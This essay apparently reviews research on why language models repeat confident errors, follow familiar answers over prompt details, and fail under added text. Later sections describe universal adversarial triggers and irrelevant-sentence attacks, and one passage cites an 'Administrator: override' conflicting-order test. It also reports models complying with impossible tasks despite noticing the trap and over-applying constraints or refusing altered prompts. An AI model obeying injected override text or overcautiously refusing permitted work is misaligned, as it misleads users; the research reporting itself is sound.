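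The test repeats a single prompt, so it can't show that an error is context-invariant. It also doesn't show that the right answer is very unlikely on that prompt. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 15 equivalent wrong answers in a row still leave a probability of up to 18 percent for other answers. The low temperature also hides some variety. If a model is choosing between two one-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds. An answer that comes up 82 percent of the time at 0.5 would come up about 68 percent of the time at 1.

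A model can also be wrong on every try without always giving the same wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a chain of reasoning before answering, counts the letter reliably.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The questions affected may still differ between models, since a larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but repeat a single wrong answer to other questions on which the smaller model's answers varied.

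### Why asking again doesn't expose them

A common way to catch errors is to ask a model several times and distrust answers that vary. Tan and colleagues compared this with other methods using a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

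| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Using disagreement between repeated answers to detect errors can work worse than guessing, because right answers sometimes vary too. Suppose repeated errors show no disagreement, while 10 percent of right answers show a little. The method then rates those right answers as more suspicious than the errors. The other 90 percent tie with the errors, and each tie counts as half, so the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

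The probe's score suggests that something inside the model differs between its repeated errors and its right answers. But the probe may have partly learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained it on trivia questions and tested it on science questions, its score on repeated errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

For the last row, the researchers had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, then trained another probe on the second model's activity. Part of the benefit comes from using a model that knows more. When a Qwen model with 72 billion weights checked one with 7 billion, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activity. But even a small Llama model raised the combined score from 0.825 to 0.845, though its probe was slightly worse than the Qwen model's own. The two models must have had somewhat different blind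 spots.

Tan and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6 percent of a mid-sized Qwen model's self-consistent errors. The Llama model is five times as large and probably got many of those questions right, so two models of equal size might share more errors. The low overlap also suggests that faulty answer keys probably explain few of the Qwen model's repeated errors. If a key marked a correct answer as wrong, two good models should both repeat that answer.

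### Errors held with high confidence

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "delusion" from psychiatry. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers. They measured confidence in several ways, including token probabilities, agreement among samples, and asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

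The choice of measure changes the results enormously. On TriviaQA, 17 percent of Mistral 7B's errors were delusions when measured by agreement and 92 percent when the model stated its confidence. A model that reports a similar high percentage for almost everything will put most of its errors over the threshold, so the second figure reveals little about how fixed the errors are. Agreement is the measure closest to Tan and colleagues' test, and it gives these results on TriviaQA:

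| Model | Wrong answers, of all questions | Delusions, of wrong answers | Delusions, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 20.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 53.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 41.9% | 10.4% |

The larger Llama model made fewer errors than the smaller one but a greater number of confident ones, while the larger Qwen model made fewer of both. On a second set of questions, taken from real web searches, delusions rose from 11 percent of all questions in the smaller Llama model to 22 percent in the larger one, but fell from 19 to 11 percent in the Qwen pair. Larger models therefore don't always produce more delusions. Delusions made up a larger share of the bigger model's errors in three of these four comparisons, but for the Qwen pair on the web searches that share fell from 32 to 22 percent.

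Xu and colleagues first tried to get models to withdraw their delusions by instructing them to answer "I don't know" when unsure. With the mildest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 2.4 percent of the questions on which it had delusions and 10.5 percent of those on which it made other errors. With the most effective prompt, it declined 40.3 and 69.7 percent. (This was one of the two strictest prompts, for which the paper prints identical text. With the other, the model declined only 11.7 percent of the delusions, so the wording that worked best is unclear.) Some of the gap between delusions and other errors follows from the definition, because the prompts told the model to decline when it was uncertain, and delusions are the errors about which it was least uncertain.

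The researchers then fine-tuned models on trivia questions, replacing the models' wrong answers with "I don't know". When a tenth of the training examples were refusals, Llama declined to answer 21.7 percent of the questions that had produced delusions and 43.9 percent of those that had produced other errors. When nine tenths were refusals, those rates rose to 96.2 and 99.1 percent, and the gap narrowed because Llama was declining 93.4 percent of all questions.

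They also showed models their own earlier answers and told them to revise any they doubted, or reply "I insist". The models gave that reply far more often for delusions than for other errors.

The refusals would count as failures under the definition of a context-invariant failure, because the model still hasn't given the right answer. These experiments show that it's hard to make a model withdraw a confident error, but they don't establish whether some other prompt would have produced the right answer.

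### Where a repeated error comes from

The simplest cause of a repeated false answer is training text that contains the error. If 60 percent of the relevant text states a falsehood and 40 percent states the truth, a model that learns those proportions will give the false answer 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature of 0.

TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, measures errors of this kind with 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models generally did worse. The test is now mainly of historical interest. Kalai and colleagues note that training after the initial next-token stage reduces common misconceptions, and TruthfulQA is not among the ten popular tests whose scoring they reviewed in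 2025. Its questions have been public for years, so a high score today could come from familiarity with them.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of false training text directly by fine-tuning a model on facts about fictional entities and mixing in wrong answers. When the wrong answers to a question were all the same, delusions rose quickly as the proportion of wrong answers increased. The model still made mistakes when the wrong answers differed from one another, but it was less likely to settle on one with confidence.

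Delusions also appeared when every training answer was correct. The model produced delusions on 206 of about 30,000 questions. These 206 had an average of 27 near neighbours in the training data, meaning similar questions that shared an answer. The model had apparently carried that answer over to a question where it was wrong. After the researchers removed similar questions and retrained the model, the delusion rate fell from 0.7 to 0.1 percent. That drop may be exaggerated, because their filter, as described, would also have removed the 206 questions themselves.

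Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, emphasise a different cause, which is that models have to guess at facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict the next token to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This explains errors that vary between tries better than errors that repeat. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

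"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that tests reward guessing. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten tests it reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

The same scoring also favours making the same guess every time. Say a model's information supports three answers with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. Always giving the first earns 0.40 points on average, while choosing in proportion to the probabilities earns

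0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

Training that rewards only right answers should therefore push a model towards repeating one guess instead of varying its guesses. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI data that fit this argument, though they don't make it themselves. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model on rewards, and matched it less closely afterwards.

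"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60 percent sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so it should decline, which scores zero. A model that is 95 percent sure of a falsehood should still answer, so the remedy does little about such errors unless training also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

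### The seahorse emoji

There has never been a seahorse emoji, but many people remember one. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) describes a September 2025 post in which a user shared an example of ChatGPT failing to recognise that the emoji doesn't exist. In a reply quoted by Futurism, ChatGPT insisted that it was real and offered emojis including a fish, a unicorn and a dragon, correcting itself along the way. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Claude did little better, while Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

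*LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, on duncan.dev, quotes two reasons that Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, suggested for the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Models may have learned it from the many people who share it. Or models and people may both assume there is a seahorse emoji because so many other sea animals have one. The second reason resembles the case of the fictional entities, where the model carried over answers from similar questions. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

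Vogel also used a method called the logit lens to look inside a model as it tried to write the emoji. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) explains that this method treats the vector at each layer as if it were the final layer's and shows which tokens would score highest. In the late layers, the vector represented something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The final step scores every token in the vocabulary by how well it matches that vector. No token matches exactly, so the model outputs a similar one.

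A made-up example with three features shows the arithmetic. Let the model's final vector be 0.6 for horse, 0.8 for fish and 1 for emoji. Each score is the sum of the products of matching features:

| Candidate | Horse | Fish | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Fish emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Horse emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

The model writes the fish because the best match is missing from its vocabulary. Once the fish is in the context, the model can recognise it as a mistake and try again. The best match is still missing on the next attempt, which explains the long strings of animals.

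The missing token explains the wrong pictures in ChatGPT's reply, but the false claim that the emoji exists needs another explanation, such as the two that Vogel offered. The reply began with "Yes", which was already false, and the vocabulary contains every word needed to say that the emoji doesn't exist. Spicker therefore goes too far in concluding that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that no amount of factual training would fix the problem.

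Later models mostly answer correctly that there is no seahorse emoji, contrary to Spicker's statement that models almost never deny it exists. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, an AI vendor's demonstration in which six models vote and then discuss, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all answered no. Only Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, initially answered yes. In another Opper round, five of the six again answered no, while Kimi made up a release date and gave the bison emoji's character code. Sonar Pro cited web pages, so its answer may not have come from its weights. The other models likely improved because their training data included some of the many texts since written about the missing emoji.

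The form of the request still matters. When Opper gave the models a choice that included presenting the seahorse emoji, all six chose to present it, although Sonar Pro and Claude noted that it doesn't exist. Kimi displayed a squid. *PhantomBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale with invented terms and names. Models made something up 33.4 percent of the time when asked what one meant, compared with 16.2 percent when asked whether it existed. These are different questions, not variations of one prompt, but the gap suggests that asking whether something exists before asking about it is a useful precaution.

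### When the context supplies the true fact

The weights view fits the origin of these errors well, since training on false or misleadingly similar text produced them in Xu and colleagues' experiments. A stored error could still give way when the context contains the truth. To test this, Xu and colleagues gave three models 20 retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question:

| Model | Right answers | Delusions | Other errors |
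|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% → 88.2% | 7.3% → 2.6% | 21.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% → 87.6% | 8.3% → 2.7% | 31.6% → 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.6% → 81.7% | 14.6% → 4.1% | 31.5% → 14.2% |

When models were given documents, delusions fell by 65 to 72 percent and other errors by 55 to 69 percent. Delusions, which are confident errors, had been much harder to get models to withdraw, but they were no harder to correct with documents. Unlike telling a model to doubt itself, giving it a passage adds new information about the question.

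Xu and colleagues don't report how often a model read the right answer in a passage and still gave its own wrong answer, but their totals set an upper limit. Llama was wrong on 28.8 percent of questions without passages and 9.5 percent with them, so at most a third of its original errors could have persisted. The limit is 31 percent for Qwen and 40 percent for Mistral. The true rates of ignoring a supplied fact are probably lower, because some passages must have lacked the answer and the researchers prompted models to use their own knowledge if the documents didn't help. The figures for delusions are harder to interpret, because the researchers counted delusions again after retrieval instead of tracking the original ones.

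Correcting a false answer through retrieval gives less support than it seems to for the access view, which holds that the model has encoded the right fact but can't recall it. The model can copy the answer from the retrieved passage without ever having stored it. The error is also likely to return once the passage is removed.

Xu and colleagues also tried a remedy they call debate, though the models exchange no arguments. Three other models answer each question, and the system discards the first model's answer if too few of them agree with it. When all three had to agree, Llama's delusions fell from 7.3 to 1.2 percent of questions, but its right answers fell from 69.3 to 31.1 percent. When only one had to agree, delusions fell to 4.3 percent and right answers to 58.8 percent. The method discards errors but doesn't correct them, and it depends on the other models differing from the first,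 since copies of the first model would tend to agree with its repeated errors.

Opper's demonstration did let models read each other's arguments. In the first round described above, the other models' arguments included the fact that the proposal for a seahorse emoji had failed. Kimi then changed its vote, with the explanation that it had mistaken the proposal for an approval. Opper's *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji?* put nearly the same question to six models. The final vote was five to one, and Kimi was apparently still the exception. One run of each is not enough to estimate how often other models' arguments change Kimi's vote. Kimi's explanation in the first round also used details that the other models had just supplied, so the true history may have come from them rather than from Kimi's own weights.

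## Familiar answers that override what the prompt says

Retrieved passages corrected most of the false answers on TriviaQA because they gave the model a fact to copy. Supplying a missing fact can't fix other errors, in which the prompt already contains the decisive detail but the model answers a better-known question instead. These errors are therefore the hardest test of the access view.

### Old puzzles with one detail changed

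In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, which must have starved to death. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed the three years to three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still chose the lions, on the grounds that the animals would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

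The researchers wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand, changing a number or condition in each so that the answer was different. The eleven models they tested solved the originals almost perfectly. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4. GPT-4o solved 29.5 percent, and five open models solved between 22.1 and 49.7 percent. As with the Alice puzzle, each variant is a new question rather than a rewording of the original.

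Careless wording explains some of the fall. In a classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. Two of them meet unless all three go the same way, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero. The models answered 3/4. One explained that it took the phrase to mean a random choice of direction, which is reasonable given the garbled wording. The expected answer to the lion variant is also doubtful, because it has the man choose the room with the fires on the assumption that they are in a fireplace. But the models were still wrong to claim that three days without food would disable a lion.

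To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o label every step of 50 solutions by the open models. About half the steps were sound, and 25 to 35 percent reached a wrong conclusion. Among the faulty premises, 24 to 27 percent rested on too little evidence, 21 to 23 percent were assumptions the puzzle didn't state, and 18 to 22 percent distorted a clue. Others carried an earlier mistake forward. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 71 percent of the time.

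Models did a little better when the prompt had instructions to read the problem twice, list the given information, avoid memorised solutions, and check the answer against the original question. The open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points. The best of them, a Qwen model, reached 56.4 percent, while the other four stayed below 40. The commercial models improved by about 10 percent.

### How a known riddle outweighs the text

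*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday. The models answered every version ten times with thinking off, and got 84.9 percent right on the original riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5 percent right on the originals and 80.5 percent on the altered versions. In 90.8 percent of the models' failures on altered riddles, they had invented a trick.

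The comparison with people is uneven, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably been trained on most of the riddles. Some models could write out the rest of a riddle almost word for word when given the first 40 percent. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

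A calculation with log-odds shows how this can happen. The log-odds are the logarithm of how many times more likely one answer is than another, and separate influences on a choice can be added together. Suppose the familiar wording gives "the horse is called Friday" a lead of 5 over the literal answer, because the two appeared together so often in training. The word "Monday" counts 3 against it:

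5 − 3 = 2

A lead of 2 makes the horse answer 88 percent likely. If the riddle were less famous and its wording added only 2, the total would be −1 and the horse answer would be 27 percent likely. "Monday" has the same effect in both cases, so the model can take the changed detail into account and still give the old answer.

These numbers are invented, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured real numbers for a question that spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who first posted the question tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

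Li and colleagues asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and calculated the log-odds of walking over driving. For comparison, they asked the same about a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations, although distance would have made no difference to the car-wash answers if the models had treated the car's presence as essential. The log-odds of walking were lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model.

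Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving at every distance, but its preference changed with distance in the same way as the other models'. It had only a weak preference for walking, +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it recommend driving. If the test had included only the original question, GPT-OSS-120B would have appeared to reason about the car.

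Familiar answers don't always override the prompt. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, and three small open models did not favor the published one. The models may never have seen the puzzles in training, though.

### A fact not used and a cue wrongly followed

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA to separate two ways of going wrong. One part has 500 everyday scenarios with two options each. In one, an inspector is waiting to pull a trailer's breakaway switch and check its brake battery, and the model has to say whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. At least one model chose to walk. The errors came to:

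| Model | Errors in 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 182 | 36.4% |

DeepSeek ran in its non-reasoning mode, which may explain part of its poor result.

At least one of the four models failed on 211 of the questions, compared with about 266 expected if they had failed independently. The three models other than DeepSeek made 143 errors in total but missed only 29 questions that DeepSeek got right. Models from four companies therefore tend to fail on the same scenarios. Disputable answers in the answer key may add to the overlap. One scenario asks how to tell a lighting operator, in the middle of a live show, where the spare cable is. The key's answer is to send a message over the headset, and tapping the operator on the shoulder and speaking counts as wrong.

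The other part, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each description fits both people except for its last fact, which rules one out. One question describes a physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics and gives Albert Einstein and Edward Witten as the choices. When the prompt gave only the two names, models were wrong on 2.5 to 37.2 percent of questions, depending on the model and its thinking level. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking level made no errors, and the worst was wrong on 3.4 percent.

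The models often had the facts they needed. In separate conversations, the researchers asked about each scientist directly, for example whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both direct questions correctly for 61 percent of the original questions it got wrong. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so the share for which the model had both facts is probably somewhat lower.

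Scientist QA thus mostly detects when a model has facts but doesn't use them. Putting the facts in the context fixes this, as it did in the codebook experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. In the everyday scenarios, the model follows the wrong cue. There is no profile to add, because the prompt already describes an inspection that needs the trailer, but the model answers as if the trip's short distance were the issue.

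Hu and colleagues attribute both errors to frequency. They prove that a model will give the wrong answer if that answer's cue and associated task were common enough in training compared with the right ones. But the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't favour either candidate, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A looser version allows the rest of the prompt to favour one candidate by a limited amount, as "Monday" does in the cowboy example. The researchers couldn't check the frequencies because they had no access to the training data. They did find that models don't simply prefer famous people, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. If frequency causes the errors, it must be the frequency of particular links, such as the one between a person and a prize.

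### Conflicting orders and impossible premises

School maths problems also have a familiar response, which is to calculate. Golsefid turned 100 of these problems into 4,473 tests for four models. No model collapsed when she reworded or reformatted the problems, but GPT-4o-mini collapsed when she added irrelevant sentences, and Microsoft's small phi4-mini collapsed when she added typos.

All four models failed under conflicting instructions, which kept the problem unchanged but added a contradictory order after it. Of the five strengths of order tested, GPT-4o-mini failed at the second, a hint to use the wrong operation, and phi4-mini at the fourth, a command with false authority. The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed only at the fifth, which used language such as "Administrator: override". It is debatable whether a model that obeys such an order has made a mistake.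 Deleting the order also removes the error, so the error isn't context-invariant.

In another set of tests, Golsefid made the problems unanswerable, so the right response was to object. Models scored between 92 and 95 percent when essential information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored only 7 to 8 percent, because they did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini scored 47 percent, even though it was the weakest at ordinary problems. The models clearly can refuse to answer. They probably do so when a number is missing because they can't complete the calculation, but an impossible premise still leaves them with every number they need.

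In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They wrote 1,145 impossible tasks, such as planning to carry water with a slotted spoon, and filled them with numbers so that they looked like calculation problems. Claude Opus 4.7 did best among twelve models, pointing out the problem and declining in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, and eight of the twelve did so in less than 30 percent. The models did worse on tasks that contained more numbers. The researchers selected tasks that had made a model fail during development, so ordinary requests would produce far fewer errors.

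Many models recognised the trap in a request and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 complied in about 56 percent of the cases where it recognised the trap, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17 percent. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure for GLM-5.1, 86.2 percent, which leaves out every case where recognising the trap led the model to refuse.

The researchers then retested the cases where four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. Each model responded correctly more than 90 percent of the time when told about the trap or asked about the underlying fact by itself. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. This is hardly surprising for these cases, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The experiment doesn't cover failures where a model noticed nothing wrong. Revealing the trap also gives away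 the answer, so it wouldn't count as a permitted context.

### What thinking and warnings change

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, OpenAI's thinking model, o3, solved 48 variants that its non-thinking model, GPT-4o, missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Thinking may not be the cause of this large gap, because the two models also have different weights.

Scientist QA is a better comparison because most models were tested on it with both more and less thinking. With only the names in the prompt, more thinking cut Claude's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 percent. DeepSeek's fell from 37.2 to 10.6 percent in its reasoning mode. GPT-5.2 barely improved, from 11.8 to 10.3 percent, and Gemini got slightly worse. The large gains fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that thinking helps a model by letting it recall related facts.

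When a misleading cue causes the failure, the right instructions can help a great deal. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car-wash question with a general procedure for structured reasoning, and the model correctly recommended driving in all 100 tries. For that question and model, at least, the access view is right. But the same procedure was much less reliable inside two longer prompts of the kind used in finished products, working in 0 of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

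Warnings also seem to work well. Wu and colleagues tried three on two models: an open-ended instruction to check first whether the task is feasible, a requirement to state explicitly whether it is feasible, and a notice that the premise might be impossible. All three raised scores substantially, and the first helped most. But every task in their test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

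Li and colleagues designed a test to catch this. It has 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two. In one version an unstated constraint requires the more laborious option, and in the other it doesn't. Someone moving a couch needs a vehicle, for example, but someone moving a lamp can carry it. A model that has learned to play safe gets the first version right and the second wrong. The table shows how often models and people chose the laborious option:

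| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The researchers used the same people's ratings to select the scenarios, so the human figures make people look slightly better than they are. Even so, most of the models' remaining errors are now in the right-hand column, where the models apply a constraint that isn't there.

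Researchers tried three general instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly made a model better at telling the two versions apart, by about 4 points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 choose the laborious option 31 points more often when nothing required it. Stating the constraint outright, such as saying that the couch is too heavy to carry, improved the weakest model by 16 points and the strongest by 7 at most.

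In the cowboy example, if a warning against trick questions lowered the horse's lead by 3, from 2 to −1, the model would answer correctly. The same warning would also count against the horse in the original riddle, where the horse is the right answer. A prompt can easily change how much evidence a model needs before it gives the familiar answer, but it is harder to get the model to give the changed detail more weight only when that detail matters.

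Newer models have improved unevenly. On the altered riddles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops and Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest. On the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by about 10 points and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by about 4, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4 percent, down from the older DeepSeek R1's 23.8. Models still struggle most with scenarios in which some object has to be present, like the car at the car wash. Only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's answers to these were correct. The ten models Li and colleagues tested said to drive 46 percent of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

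## Added text that causes errors across many prompts

Adding a few unrelated words to a prompt can make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. This differs from the car-wash question, where the misleading cue is part of the question. If the same added words cause errors on many different questions, researchers call them a universal trigger. The equivalent for image models is a universal perturbation.

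With a context-invariant failure, the question stays fixed and the error survives every change of context. With a universal trigger, the added text v stays fixed and the questions change:

for most questions q in Q: P_w(right answer | q) ≥ τ, but P_w(right answer | q + v) < τ

Deleting v removes the error, so this isn't a context-invariant failure. But the person asking may not know v is there, for example if it came from a web page. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in the safeguards that stop models from answering harmful requests.

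### From pictures to words

The idea comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one pattern for each of six networks and added it to thousands of photographs. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people could hardly see it. It changed the network's label for between 78 and 94 percent of photographs not used to compute it.

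Words can't be altered faintly, so the version of this attack for language models adds whole words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) tested small models, each built for a single task. Adding the same three words to favourable film reviews cut one model's accuracy at recognising them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, even though the researchers had ruled out words that express an opinion. Other models judged whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does, adding a single word cut their accuracy from about 90 percent to below 2 percent. Some of those words were negative and could change a sentence's meaning, so the original answer may not always have remained correct.

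A model that handles many tasks could have a weakness that affects all of them. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that chooses between answers set by a developer instead of writing text. For each set of documents, the researchers found one short piece of text that, when added, reversed Jev's answer for an average of 43 percent of documents they hadn't used in the search. Adding a neutral note reversed none. One addition, found with a question about computer science, reversed 90 to 100 percent of answers in five other tasks, such as deciding whether a news story was about sport. The additions never mentioned the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same.

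### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test on reasoning models. The team looked for misleading additions on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then tried them on R1. Of 574 altered problems that misled V3, 114 also made R1 answer incorrectly. When people checked these, only about 60 percent kept the original problem's meaning.

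The researchers chose three sentences from the problems that passed. The sentences, which fit any problem, were a piece of financial advice, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer. The researchers added each one to 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, and the error rate of a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8 to 8 percent.

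This tripling is weaker evidence than it looks. The higher figures count a problem as wrong if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to slip. If R1's ordinary errors were independent, three harmless sentences would produce

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4 percent

The same calculation for the Qwen model gives 8.2 percent. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so harmless sentences would probably do less than this, but the results for single sentences are a fairer measure:

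| Added sentence | R1's errors | Qwen model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | × 1.7 | × 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | × 1.0 | × 1.24 |
| Question suggesting a number | × 2.0 | × 1.24 |

The paper's most quoted claim, that the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, doesn't match these figures. The sentence that affected R1 most proposes an answer, so it isn't really irrelevant. In one triangle problem, R1 answered correctly in 2,346 tokens. With the suggestion added, it wrote 16,420 tokens, failed to find a solution and settled on the suggested number.

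*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 newer models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Each problem had its own passage, so the test measures a general weakness to irrelevant text, not the effect of one universal trigger. With the passages added, accuracy fell by 12.3 points from 58.7 percent, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Some passages may have been reasonable to take into account, but this is hard to check because Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them.

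Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points of accuracy and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But the reasoning models started with much higher accuracy, so they lost a smaller share of their correct answers (17 percent, compared with 31 percent for the others).

Meaningless text has a different effect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put up to 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard tests. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5's average score on each test changed by less than a point and GPT-5.4's by about two at most. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more. On one test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, while it improved on others.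 Mistral Large 3 lost 47 points on its worst tenth. The made-up words therefore caused many errors without being universal triggers, and a study that reported only averages would have missed most of these errors.

The strongest models are also less affected by distorted text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. The strongest models were largely unaffected, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open reasoning models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average.

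### Why one addition can affect many questions

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies the numbers in an input x by fixed weights w, adds them up and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. Adding v to the input gives

score(x + v) = score(x) + w·v

The last term doesn't depend on x, so a single v shifts every score by the same amount in the same direction. If w·v is −2, for example, every input that scored between 0 and 2 changes its label, and the other inputs keep theirs.

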